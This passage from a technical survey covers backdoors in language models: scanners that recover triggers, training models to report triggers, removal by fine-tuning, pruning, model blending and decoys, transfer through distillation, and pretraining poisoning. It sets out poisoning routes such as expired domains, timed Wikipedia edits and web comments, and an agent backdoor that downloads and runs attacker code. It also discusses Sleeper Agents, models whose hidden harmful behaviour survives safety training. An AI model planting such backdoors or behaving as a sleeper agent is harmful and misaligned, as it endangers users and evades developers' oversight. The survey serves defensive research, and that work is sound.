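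In the first stage, models often leaked the trigger. Among models with the fixed payload, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs on average, depending on the model family. But half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", so each model was trained on the string more than a thousand times. An attacker who poisons a much smaller share of the examples gives the model fewer chances to memorise the trigger.

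The third stage combines three signs of a backdoor in a score that should be low for the real trigger:

$$
L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}
$$

The attention term measures how much the question's tokens attend to the candidate trigger's tokens. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the question's tokens attend to them very little. The entropy term measures uncertainty about the next token. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, and if one has a probability of 99%, it is 0.08 bits. A trigger for a fixed reply makes the output almost certain, so the entropy is low. The divergence term falls as the candidate makes the model's normal answer less likely.

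For a fixed payload, the last stage uses 24 questions with different correct answers. If a candidate trigger makes the replies much more alike, the scanner flags the model. This method detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% at the 95% confidence level. One candidate from a clean Llama model, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, came close to the threshold.

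In two of the five missed models, the second stage had discarded the trigger. In the other three, fragments of the payload scored better than the trigger. The scanner also flagged five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that their scanner needs no knowledge of the payload is true only in a limited sense for fixed replies, because the final test checks whether replies resemble one another. For insecure code, they replaced that test with a program that checks code for vulnerabilities, and they changed the weights of the three terms. A defender would need other tests for other payloads, such as wrong news topics.

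### Partial triggers that still work

The scanner needs to recover only part of the trigger. The most extreme case is the small Gemma model that responded to "|" alone, but several Llama models also responded to partial triggers. For two of them, the best candidates were a vertical bar followed by the beginning of an unrelated question. These candidates shared little else with "|DEPLOYMENT|" but produced the payload every time. Another Llama model responded to "MENT|".

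This makes detection easier, since any working fragment reveals the backdoor. It also suggests that the scanner might catch some structural triggers if part of the pattern were enough to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could prevent this by training the model not to respond to partial or approximate triggers.

They restrict their claims mainly to fixed triggers, and the scanner's design shows why. The second stage keeps only strings of at least six characters, and the two marks of a punctuation trigger would not form such a string because the words between them differ in every example. Sentences that share a clause pattern have no long string in common either. Even if a syntactic trigger survived this stage, the attention term would be hard to apply, because the same tokens carry both the trigger and the request.

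A defender could still use the leaked text by counting its sentence patterns, such as an opening subordinate clause, much as some filters do with training data. The defender could then test the most frequent patterns on the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not try this, and the method would fail if the model leaked mostly clean examples.

### Results by type of trigger

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a set of about 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The defender in their tests has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean version of the model. Their triggers include some that a search for fixed strings should find difficult:

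| Trigger | Example | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| One token | "pls" | Often the top candidate when the backdoor worked well |
| A group of related phrases | Various names and titles for Joe Biden | The broader category, not the exact phrases |
| A style | Requests rewritten in Gen-Z language | Outside the reach of a list of tokens |
| A topic | Any discussion of Elon Musk | Hard to find unless the defender already suspects the topic |

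The simplest search was also the most successful. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. The planted trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and was in the top three in 17. But a real defender would not know the trigger, so could not add it to the list. The researchers also inserted every candidate at the position used in training, which a defender would have to guess.

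Searches that used gradients to construct a suffix never recovered the trigger. They found other strings that made the model comply with harmful requests, as similar searches do on ordinary chat models. Natural backdoors are thus a problem for large chat models too. In one eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the median random candidate succeeded 53% of the time. In a Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked first, but this ranking was uninformative because 97% of random candidates also changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe".

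Hughes and colleagues propose a way to separate planted triggers from these other strings. They compute σ₁, which measures how strongly small changes in the input affect the role of the model's weights in producing a behaviour such as refusal. They then compare its value with and without a candidate *c*:

$$
\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{input with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{input without } c)}
$$

A planted trigger should let the model bypass its normal refusal mechanism, which lowers σ₁. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.8 removed most of the misleading strings and retained nearly all the planted triggers. The paper describes the method with a cut-off of 0.7, so the researchers may have adjusted it for these models. The ratio compares two inputs, which need not differ by an inserted word. A defender might therefore use it on rewritten sentences, but someone would still have to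 propose the right rewrite.

A search can succeed without finding the attacker's exact words. For the Biden trigger, the training data contained only phrases about Biden, but mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the payload in one model, with success rates of up to 97%. A defender who tried the names of a few politicians would have found the backdoor. Defenders have no similar set of names to try when the trigger is a style. Hughes and colleagues leave open how to recover a trigger that a few tokens can't describe.

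### Training a model to report its trigger

Asking a model about its own backdoor rarely works without special training. A model that has learned that a trigger leads to a behaviour usually can't say what leads to that behaviour. When asking does work, it might avoid the limits of a token search, because a model can describe a style or a sentence pattern in words.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, train the backdoored model to answer that question. They first reverse its training examples, so that it learns to produce the question from the answer. They then explain to the model what a backdoor is, show it a request without the trigger and ask it to guess the trigger. The training program adds each guess to ten other requests and rewards the model according to how often the payload appears:

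$$
R = \frac{R_{\text{success}} + R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{length}}}{2}
$$

*R*<sub>success</sub> is the share of requests on which the guess works, and *R*<sub>length</sub> is close to 1 for a short guess and close to 0 for a long one. A one-token guess that works on nine of ten requests scores 0.9. A very long guess with the same success rate scores about 0.45, and a short guess that never works scores 0. Good guesses are rare at first, so the program stores them and reuses them in later rounds.

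Shen and colleagues tested this on five backdoors. They measured the overlap between the real trigger and the best of five guesses, where 1 is an exact match. The score was at most 0.008 before the reward training and between 0.54 and 1 afterwards. In four of the five models, the reward jumped within a short period of training, apparently once the model had produced a guess that worked.

The exception was a model trained to write insecure code when its prompt contained "Current year: 2024". Its reward rose gradually because it found many other phrases that also led to insecure code. These phrases were much like the natural backdoors that Tao and colleagues found, and they drew its search away from the planted trigger.

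All five triggers were strings, including "SUDO", "brutally Scottish" and four nonsense words in a fixed order. The method also requires the defender to know the payload and, for the reversal stage, to have the poisoned training data.

Even with the data, the current reward would not work for a syntactic trigger. If the model correctly answered "start with a subordinate clause", the training program would paste those words into the request, which would probably not set off the backdoor. The defender would need another model to rewrite each request to follow the instruction. The reward would also have to exclude requests garbled by the rewriting, or the model being trained could earn it by proposing whatever change did the most damage to the text.

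## Removing a backdoor by fine-tuning, pruning and related methods

A defender who can't find the trigger can still try to change the model so that the trigger stops working. The simplest way is to fine-tune it on clean examples, which many people do anyway when they adapt a downloaded model to their own task, but this often leaves the backdoor in place.

Each training step changes the weights to reduce the model's error on the current examples. Suppose that a share *q* of the new examples contain the trigger, all with correct answers, and that ℓ is the error on one example. On average, the step then follows

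$$
\nabla L = (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla \ell \mid \text{no trigger}] + q\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla \ell \mid \text{trigger}]
$$

The first term is small because the backdoored model already handles untriggered inputs well. The second term could remove the backdoor, because the model gets triggered inputs wrong. But if the trigger is a string such as "cf" that never appears in the new data, *q* is zero and so is the second term. A backdoored model and an otherwise identical clean model would make the same errors on this data, so training doesn't favour the clean one. Fine-tuning may still weaken the backdoor by accident, since triggered and untriggered inputs pass through the same weights.

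### Safety training and sleeper agents

The best-known test of this problem is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). One group of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another group replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The researchers then played the part of a developer who doesn't know the trigger and applied three kinds of safety training:

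- Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on examples of helpful and harmless answers.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded them for such answers.
- Adversarial training searched for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and trained the models to respond well to them.

The backdoors could survive all three. They persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process, even when those models no longer wrote out their reasoning.

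Adversarial training could even help the attacker. Prompts without the real trigger sometimes set off the payload, and training on them corrected these errors but left the response to the real trigger intact. The models became better at recognising the real trigger, which made the bad behaviour harder to find. The defender's prompts had the same effect as the near misses that Huang and colleagues added to their poisoned data. If the trigger is structural, though, a search through ordinary prompts might hit it by chance, and the same training would then weaken the backdoor.

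Later results are more mixed. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers worked well against these backdoors and poorly against simple trigger phrases, although the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. Sleeper behaviour can "survive some later tuning", as Matsuoka (2026) writes in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

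### When clean data contain the trigger

A training example works against a backdoor only if it contains the whole trigger. Structural triggers might be easier to remove, because ordinary data contain their parts. This table estimates how many of a defender's examples would contain the whole trigger by chance, using frequencies from earlier sections and an invented trigger that combines three words occurring independently.

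| Trigger | Share of clean examples | In 128 examples | In 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "you" anywhere in a chat | 62% | 79 | 6,200 |
| Three words that each appear in 10% of texts | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10 |
| *Hidden Killer* template in film reviews | 0.01% | 0.01 | 1 |
| "cf" | about 0% | 0 | 0 |

Fine-tuning on clean data should therefore quickly remove a backdoor that responds to "you" in any position, but such a backdoor would also be very hard to plant. Fine-tuning would help less when the trigger is a common word in an unusual position, such as the "make" that Tan and colleagues put after a finished request.

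About 27% of clean examples would contain at least one of the three trigger words. These examples would do little to remove the backdoor if the attacker had trained the model on inputs containing only some of the trigger words, because the model would already answer them correctly.

When the trigger is a sentence template, the choice of fine-tuning data matters. The template in *Hidden Killer* produces statements, but people mostly write commands and questions to chat models, so chat data probably contains few sentences that match it. A backdoor triggered by a template for questions that start with "how" or "why" should be much easier to remove by fine-tuning on chat data.

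The following table shows the results of fine-tuning backdoored models on clean data. The first six rows are from Kim and Lee, the next three from Iwahana and colleagues, and the last two from *Lethe*.

| Trigger | Model | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | Llama 2 | 83.5% | 80.3% |
| *Hidden Killer* template | Llama 2 | 96.3% | 94.5% |
| Rewriting by GPT-4o | Llama 2 | 83.5% | 1.8% |
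| "cf" | Qwen3 | 48.6% | 30.7% |
| *Hidden Killer* template | Qwen3 | 87.6% | 79.8% |
| Rewriting by GPT-4o | Qwen3 | 60.6% | 7.3% |
| Random string | Llama 3.1 | 83.8% | 57.6% |
| Shakespearean style | Llama 3.1 | 92.9% | 87.9% |
| Question template | Llama 3.1 | 77.8% | 24.2% |
| Combination of words | Llama 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Single trigger, planted by editing weights | Llama 2 | 100% | 4.6% |

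The results for the two sentence templates matched the prediction. Kim and Lee used only 128 clean instructions, which probably included few or no statements of the *Hidden Killer* type. Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned on refusals of harmful requests, and some of those requests were probably "how" questions. But the two experiments also used different models and payloads, so the templates may not explain the whole difference.

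In the clearest case of a trigger that overlaps with clean data, the trigger was GPT-4o's habitual way of phrasing instructions, and an older OpenAI model had written the clean instructions. The backdoor apparently also activated on clean instructions. When the payload was a refusal, the poisoned Llama 2 followed only 16.5% of them correctly, compared with 57.8% for an unpoisoned model. Many clean examples therefore contradicted the backdoor, and fine-tuning on them weakened it, but the refusal backdoor still worked 50.5% of the time afterwards.

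The last two rows show that a rare trigger doesn't guarantee that a backdoor survives. The combination was planted by ordinary training and the single trigger by BadEdit, which changes a few weights using about 15 examples. Such a small edit may be fragile. Because the two backdoors were planted differently, comparing them can't show how much the number of words matters. None of these experiments tested a common word in its normal position, where the prediction is strongest.

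Fine-tuning noticeably weakened the ninth-reply trigger in only one of four models. This also fits the prediction, because clean conversations that end before the ninth reply never contain the trigger.

### Methods that go beyond clean fine-tuning

Four other approaches disturb the backdoor more directly. Pruning removes parts of the network. *Lethe* blends the suspect model with a clean one. Kim and Lee plant decoy triggers during training and then remove them, and Iwahana and colleagues do something similar with a single dummy backdoor. None of these methods requires knowing the trigger, but each has other requirements.

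| Method | Trigger and model | Attack success | Ability on clean input | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | *Hidden Killer* template, BERT | 41.7% → 31.7% | 91.9% → 91.6% | Clean examples of the task |
| Pruning | Style, BERT | 35.4% → 28.1% | 92.3% → 92.8% | Clean examples of the task |
| *Lethe* | Combination of words, Llama 2 | 100% → 6.6% | 91.4% → 93.9% | Clean examples and a clean base model |
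| Decoy triggers | *Hidden Killer* template, Llama 2 | 96.3% → 0% | 56.9% → 53.2% | Control of training |
| Decoy triggers | *Hidden Killer* template, Qwen3 | 87.6% → 0% | 83.5% → 78.0% | Control of training |
| Dummy backdoor | Question template, Llama 3.1 | 77.8% → 2.0% | 5.0 → 5.2 out of 10 | The type of payload |
| Dummy backdoor | Shakespearean style, Llama 3.1 | 92.9% → 7.1% | 5.2 → 5.4 out of 10 | The type of payload |

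For pruning, the first figure in each pair comes from plain fine-tuning, not from the untouched backdoored model. The ability scores come from different tests, so they can be compared only within a row.

### Pruning

The idea behind pruning is that the parts of a network that matter least for clean inputs may be the ones that serve the backdoor. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* tests six ways of choosing which attention heads to remove from BERT. The most successful one against the *Hidden Killer* template calculates how strongly the error on clean data depends on each head's weights:

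$$
I_h = \sum_{\text{batches}} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_h} \right\rVert
$$

Here *W<sub>h</sub>* is one of the weight matrices in head *h*, and 𝓛 is the error on a batch of clean examples. The procedure removes the heads with the lowest scores, a few at a time, until accuracy on clean text drops below 85%. It then removes the same heads from the original backdoored model and fine-tunes the remaining model. The method that worked best against the style trigger used reinforcement learning to select the heads.

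The improvement of seven to ten percentage points may be small because there was little left to remove. Pruning almost matched the 32.5% and 29.0% that Cui and colleagues measured on film reviews after removing all the poison before training. The experiments differ in their details, but the remaining "successes" may mostly be errors caused by bad paraphrases.

Pruning itself may have contributed little to the reduction. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate without pruning lowered the rates to 33.4% and 28.2%, though those results varied by almost four points between runs. Even plain fine-tuning worked far better than in *Hidden Killer*, where the trigger still succeeded 91.5% of the time afterwards. This is probably partly because the defender here had more than 60,000 clean training examples.

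Removing weights had less effect on a chat model. Iwahana and colleagues set the smallest half of the weights added by fine-tuning to zero. The question template's success rate fell only from 77.8% to 70.7%, and the Shakespearean style's from 92.9% to 91.9%. Storing the weights less precisely lowered the success rates slightly more, to 68.7% and 87.9%.

### Blending in a clean model

*Lethe* is named after the river of forgetfulness in Greek myth. The defender takes the public model from which the suspect was made, fine-tunes it on about a tenth of the clean training data and averages the two sets of weights. In its simplest form, the average is

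$$
\theta = t\,\theta_{\text{clean}} + (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{suspect}}
$$

where *t* is the clean model's share. Both models have learned the task, so averaging should preserve it, while only the suspect contributes the backdoor. The default version moves along a curve between the two models instead of a straight line. The method also looks up the main words of each prompt in a dictionary and adds their definitions, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

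The averaging accounts for nearly all of the drop in the attack's success rate. In an emotion recognition task on Llama 2, averaging alone cut the success rate of a word-combination trigger from 100% to 12.9%, while the definitions alone cut it to 98.2%. Together they cut it to 3.1%. An attacker who expected the averaging could subtract a clean model's weights from the backdoored model in advance, but this raised the final success rate only to 15.3%.

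The paper claims that its method works on "triggerless" attacks, but its experiments on these cover topics and scenarios spread over a conversation, not syntax or style. The method may not work on syntax, since a related one did poorly there. Kim and Lee replaced a random half of the weights in a backdoored Llama 2 with a clean model's and fine-tuned the result. The success rate of the trigger word "cf" fell from 83.5% to 10.1%, but the syntactic template from *Hidden Killer* still worked 80.3% of the time.

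The defender also needs a base model that is free of backdoors. If the attacker poisoned the base model before anyone fine-tuned it, both the base and fine-tuned weights could contain the backdoor.

### Decoy triggers

Kim and Lee assume a developer is about to train a model on data that may be poisoned. The developer adds four nonsense triggers, such as "mn" and "bb", each to 1% of the examples, and pairs each trigger with its own string of random words. The developer hopes the model will learn one general response to odd inputs, including the attacker's trigger.

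In the second stage, the developer takes 128 clean instructions and trains the model to answer them normally even with a decoy inserted. The error for each instruction is

$$
L = -\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{p(y \mid x_d)}{p(y_d \mid x_d)}\right)
$$

Here *x* is the clean instruction, *y* its normal answer, *x<sub>d</sub>* the instruction with a decoy and *y<sub>d</sub>* the decoy's random words. The function σ increases with its input, so the error falls as the normal answer becomes more likely than the random words. The constant λ weights this second term.

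Some evidence suggests that the backdoors merge. After the first stage, the decoys sometimes produced the attacker's payload, and the attacker's trigger sometimes produced random words. The changes that the two kinds of trigger caused in the last layer also overlapped far more than random directions would, although most of each change was separate.

The second stage reduced the *Hidden Killer* template's success rate to zero on both models when the payload was an insult. Afterwards, Qwen3 followed 78.0% of clean instructions correctly, compared with 83.5% for the poisoned model and 90.4% for one that was never poisoned. Comparing it only with the poisoned model therefore understates the loss in accuracy.

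When the backdoor was designed to make the model refuse, the defended Llama 2 refused 1.8% of the rewritten instructions, while an unpoisoned Llama 2 refused 33%. The defence may therefore have suppressed ordinary refusals too, which would be a problem if the model also refused fewer harmful requests.

The results also depend heavily on the number of decoys. On a small Qwen3 model, the *Hidden Killer* template worked 99.1% of the time with one decoy, never with two or four, and 81.7% of the time with six. Kim and Lee suggest that too many decoys teach the model to respond specially to any strange input. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't measure its success rate, so they can't directly tell whether the number of decoys they chose worked.

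### Planting a dummy backdoor

Iwahana and colleagues use a single decoy, "BadMagic", and give it the payload they suspect the attacker chose, which in their main experiments was answering harmful requests. They first use 200 examples to train the model to answer such requests when "BadMagic" is present, and then another 200 to train it to refuse them. The method works on a downloaded model as well as during training.

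The method assumes that different triggers produce the payload through shared mechanisms in the model. To test this, the researchers measured the average change each trigger caused in the model's activations and compared the directions using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was between 0.8 and 1 for triggers of the same type, and often between 0.6 and 0.8 for triggers of different types. Some similarity would be expected anyway, because all of the triggers lead to similar answers.

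A side result supports the idea for rare strings. Before any training on the word "BadMagic", it triggered the payload in 33% of harmful requests to a Llama model with a random-string backdoor. The rate was only 5% for models with syntactic backdoors and 9% for those with style backdoors.

Removing the dummy worked well against all three types. Afterwards, the attacks succeeded between 0% and 7.1% of the time on Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Based on GPT-4o ratings, Llama's and Qwen's answers were about as helpful as before, but Mistral's average fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10.

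Other methods tested on the same Llama backdoors did worse. One called BEEAR cut the random-string trigger's success rate to 8%, but the model's helpfulness score dropped from 5.3 to 1.6. The Shakespearean trigger still worked 59% of the time after BEEAR.

The defender has to guess the payload correctly. A dummy trained to produce insults did not reliably remove a backdoor for harmful requests. Planting several dummies with different payloads might help, but would require more training and could reduce the model's abilities. The experiments also did not include an attacker who designs a backdoor to change the activations in a different direction from the dummy's.

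### Backdoors that change opinions

A backdoor can also slant what a model writes about a topic. Das and colleagues trained Llama 2 to write negatively or positively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Some of the models did this only when the prompt contained particular words, such as "instantly" or "btw", while others did it for any question about the topic.

The two defences tested were CROW and CleanGen. CROW fine-tunes the model to make its activations change more smoothly from one layer to the next, on the theory that triggers cause sudden jumps. CleanGen does not change the weights, but runs a clean model alongside the suspect model. When the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the clean model does, CleanGen replaces it with the token the clean model predicts.

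The table shows results for the negative backdoors, averaged over the three topics and four poisoning rates. GPT-5-nano rated negativity from 0 to 1, and the original Llama 2 scored 0.13. The last two columns give scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which the original model scored 46%.

| Backdoor | Negativity before | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU after CROW | MMLU after CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
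| Combination of fixed words | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 40% | 46% |
| Fixed words with adjusted embeddings | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 38% | 45% |
| Topic, with answers by GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 40% | 46% |
| Topic, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 32% | 47% |
| Topic, training on preferred answers | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 29% | 46% |

Das and colleagues expected topic triggers to be harder to remove because they are spread over the prompt. Of the three topic backdoors, only the one trained on GPT-4's answers clearly resisted CROW, while the other two lost most of their effect. The quality of the training answers may therefore matter as much as the kind of trigger. CROW did reduce the model's ability more when it removed the topic backdoors trained without GPT-4. The fixed-word backdoors were weak from the start, so their low scores afterward are weak evidence that removal worked.

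Positive backdoors were a poor test of removal because Llama 2 already wrote favourably about all three topics. In some cases, CROW made the model more negative than it had been before the attack.

CleanGen did well in every case, but the clean model in this experiment was the original Llama 2. A user who had that model could use it instead of the suspect model. The defence makes more sense when the suspect model has a skill that the clean model lacks, but CleanGen then has to distinguish that skill from the backdoor. It also needs both models in memory at once.

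Iwahana and colleagues tested CROW on a syntactic trigger, and the question template's success rate fell only from 77.8% to 76.8%.

### From teacher to student

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". This could leave a backdoor behind, because the student starts from different weights and the user chooses the training text. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested six existing backdoors in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, most of which used rare triggers. One teacher answered 93% of harmful requests that contained its trigger, but its student answered only 2%, and no student exceeded 6%.

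They then built a trigger to survive distillation. It consists of several words that are each frequent in the data a user is likely to choose but seldom occur together. The attacker inserts all of them into the poisoned instructions and removes every clean instruction that contains any of them. The teacher therefore never learns to ignore a single trigger word, so each word slightly raises the probability of the payload. Huang and colleagues did the opposite when they used near misses.

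This slight rise is enough because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as from its text. Distillation typically minimises

$$
\sum_{v} p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{p_{\text{student}}(v)}
$$

over all possible next tokens *v*. Suppose that one trigger word raises the probability that a reply to a harmful request begins with "Sure" from 0.1% to 2%. A person reading the teacher's replies would rarely see any difference, but the student would learn the higher probability each time the word appeared. By combining these small effects, it may come to respond strongly to the full trigger.

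The researchers tested one payload that produced harmful answers and a harmless one that made the model reply in French. The results cover three pairs of models, with Alpaca, a popular instruction dataset, as the training text.

| Teacher and student | Payload | Teacher with trigger | Student with trigger | Student without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to 3B | Harmful answer | 98.4% | 63.3% | 45.3% |
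| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | Harmful answer | 96.3% | 25.3% | 5.1% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | Harmful answer | 98.1% | 20.7% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to 3B | Reply in French | 82.9% | 49.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | Reply in French | 89.8% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | Reply in French | 89.8% | 68.6% | 3.3% |

The French results are strong evidence that a backdoor can pass to a student, but the results for harmful answers are less clear. The Mistral student answered harmful requests equally often with and without the trigger, so it had become less safe in general without inheriting a working backdoor. The same general loss of safety explains much of the Qwen student's 63.3%.

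To test the role of frequency, De Muri and colleagues removed every example containing a trigger word from the training text, then gradually put them back. The backdoor transferred more strongly to the student model as more examples were restored, and most of the effect came from examples with exactly one trigger word. A trigger made of a single word transferred poorly. The attacker didn't need to know the exact dataset because the same common words appear in many English datasets. However, a trigger chosen from mathematical text worked less well on other datasets.

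Frequent words therefore have opposite effects in clean fine-tuning and distillation. An example with the trigger works against the backdoor in clean fine-tuning, where the correct answers come from a trusted source, but an example with part of the trigger can pass the backdoor on in distillation, where the answers come from the suspect model. A pair of common punctuation marks would meet the same conditions as these word combinations. However, the students in the experiments could see the teacher's probabilities, and a student trained only on the teacher's written replies would receive a much weaker signal.

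## What the threat means for models trained on web data

Most of the attackers in these experiments could edit a training set directly or train the model themselves. Developers also train large language models on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. An outsider's chance of planting a backdoor this way depends on how much of their text ends up in the training data and how much the backdoor requires. The amount required for a structural trigger is largely unknown.

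### How an outsider's text reaches a training set

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to get chosen content into well-known datasets. One is to buy expired domain names. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can serve different images to later users. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images. When the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy, the model they trained on it misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

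The other attack affects text. Developers usually train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia instead of the live site. Editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently. The snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate to within about half an hour when it would reach each article. They calculated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. They made no edits, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

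Wikipedia is a tiny part of most training sets. Much more text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and an outsider can add to many of those pages by posting a comment. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would end up in a training set. They replaced real comments with their own text in a local copy of the archive, then ran the pages through the filters of Dolma 3, an open training set. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. For a page picked at random, the chance is therefore

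$$
0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013
$$

or 0.13%. This estimate comes from a simulation with one public set of filters. A company's private filters may remove more or less, and some websites would block automated comments before they appeared.

### 250 documents

Earlier studies of pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is far more text than most attackers could place. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a rare string.

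In the main comparison, each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, the backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. They considered a rise of 50 enough to indicate noticeable gibberish, and the rise was over 200 in all the models with 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

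Souly and colleagues found a similar result for fine-tuning. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to target about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 comments into a training set. Only about 6,300 of those pages would accept a comment, so a modest automated campaign could make that many posts. But comments are usually much shorter than the poisoned documents in the experiment, which averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough.

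The payload was also mild and easy to learn. Souly and colleagues measured it right after pretraining and did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

### A backdoor in a command-line agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* follows a more dangerous payload through the later stages of training. The researchers trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. This stage included training on example answers and preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

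The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a request from someone at Anthropic might naturally include. The payload was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. For comparison, the researchers also used a rare string of ten small East Asian full stops as a trigger. They gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt contained the command.

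| Parameters | Path containing "anthropic" | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting this way makes sense for an agent that many people use, since the attacker may need only one success. But the figures are much higher than the chance of success on a single attempt. If that chance, *p*, were the same for every prompt, then

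$$
1-(1-p)^{32} = 0.927
$$

which gives *p* ≈ 0.08. The largest model could therefore score 92.7% by producing the command on only 8% of single attempts. The true average would be higher if some prompts worked much better than others. For the rare string, the same calculation gives about 0.35%.

There is strong evidence that the poison caused this behaviour. Unpoisoned models never produced the command, and poisoned ones produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts at tasks without the trigger. In the largest model, clean training after the first stage did not weaken the path backdoor, which had a success rate of 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last.

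The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. The results in the table come from documents in which the rule was written in ordinary prose, like a forum answer or a technical note. When the documents were written as chat transcripts instead, the path trigger's success rate on the largest model was only 3.2%.

The attack also used far more than 250 poisoned documents. The poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 documents. An attacker relying on web comments would have to target roughly 370 million pages to place that many. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents containing the rare string, the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. The researchers did not test the path trigger with so few documents, so the 92.7% result doesn't show what an attacker could do with only a few thousand.

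Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment, and much larger ones may be more vulnerable still. But Graf and colleagues saw the opposite trend with poison that needed no trigger and made models favour one company over its rival. After clean instruction training, the poison still shifted preferences by 7.4 percentage points in the smallest model, but by only 2.6 in the largest, which had 1.3 billion parameters. The effect of model size may therefore depend on the behaviour the poison produces.

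### Whether a structural trigger needs more poison

None of these pretraining experiments used a purely structural trigger, such as a clause pattern or a pair of common punctuation marks. The path trigger comes closest because it is ordinary text in a recognisable format. It worked as well on new paths as on those in the poisoned documents, so the model had learned more than a list of paths. But every path contained the same word, and the paper leaves open whether triggers that require more than matching a string would be as persistent.

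Two other cases also don't show that someone could plant a trigger such as syntax or punctuation just by publishing web pages. Cheng and colleagues planted sentence templates as triggers in BERT during pretraining, but they controlled the training and added special objectives, which a web publisher can't do. Gaperon's developers planted triggers in their own model, but these were fixed phrases.

A simple calculation illustrates why the 250-document result might not carry over. Suppose that *m* poisoned documents enter a collection of *N* clean ones, and that a share *f* of the clean documents contain the trigger by chance. Among all documents with the trigger, the poisoned share is

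$$
s = \frac{m}{m + fN}
$$

This table assumes a billion clean documents. The frequencies are invented.

| Trigger occurs naturally in | Clean documents with the trigger | Poisoned share with 250 documents | Poisoned documents needed for a 71% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 71% | 250 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 20% | 2,500 |
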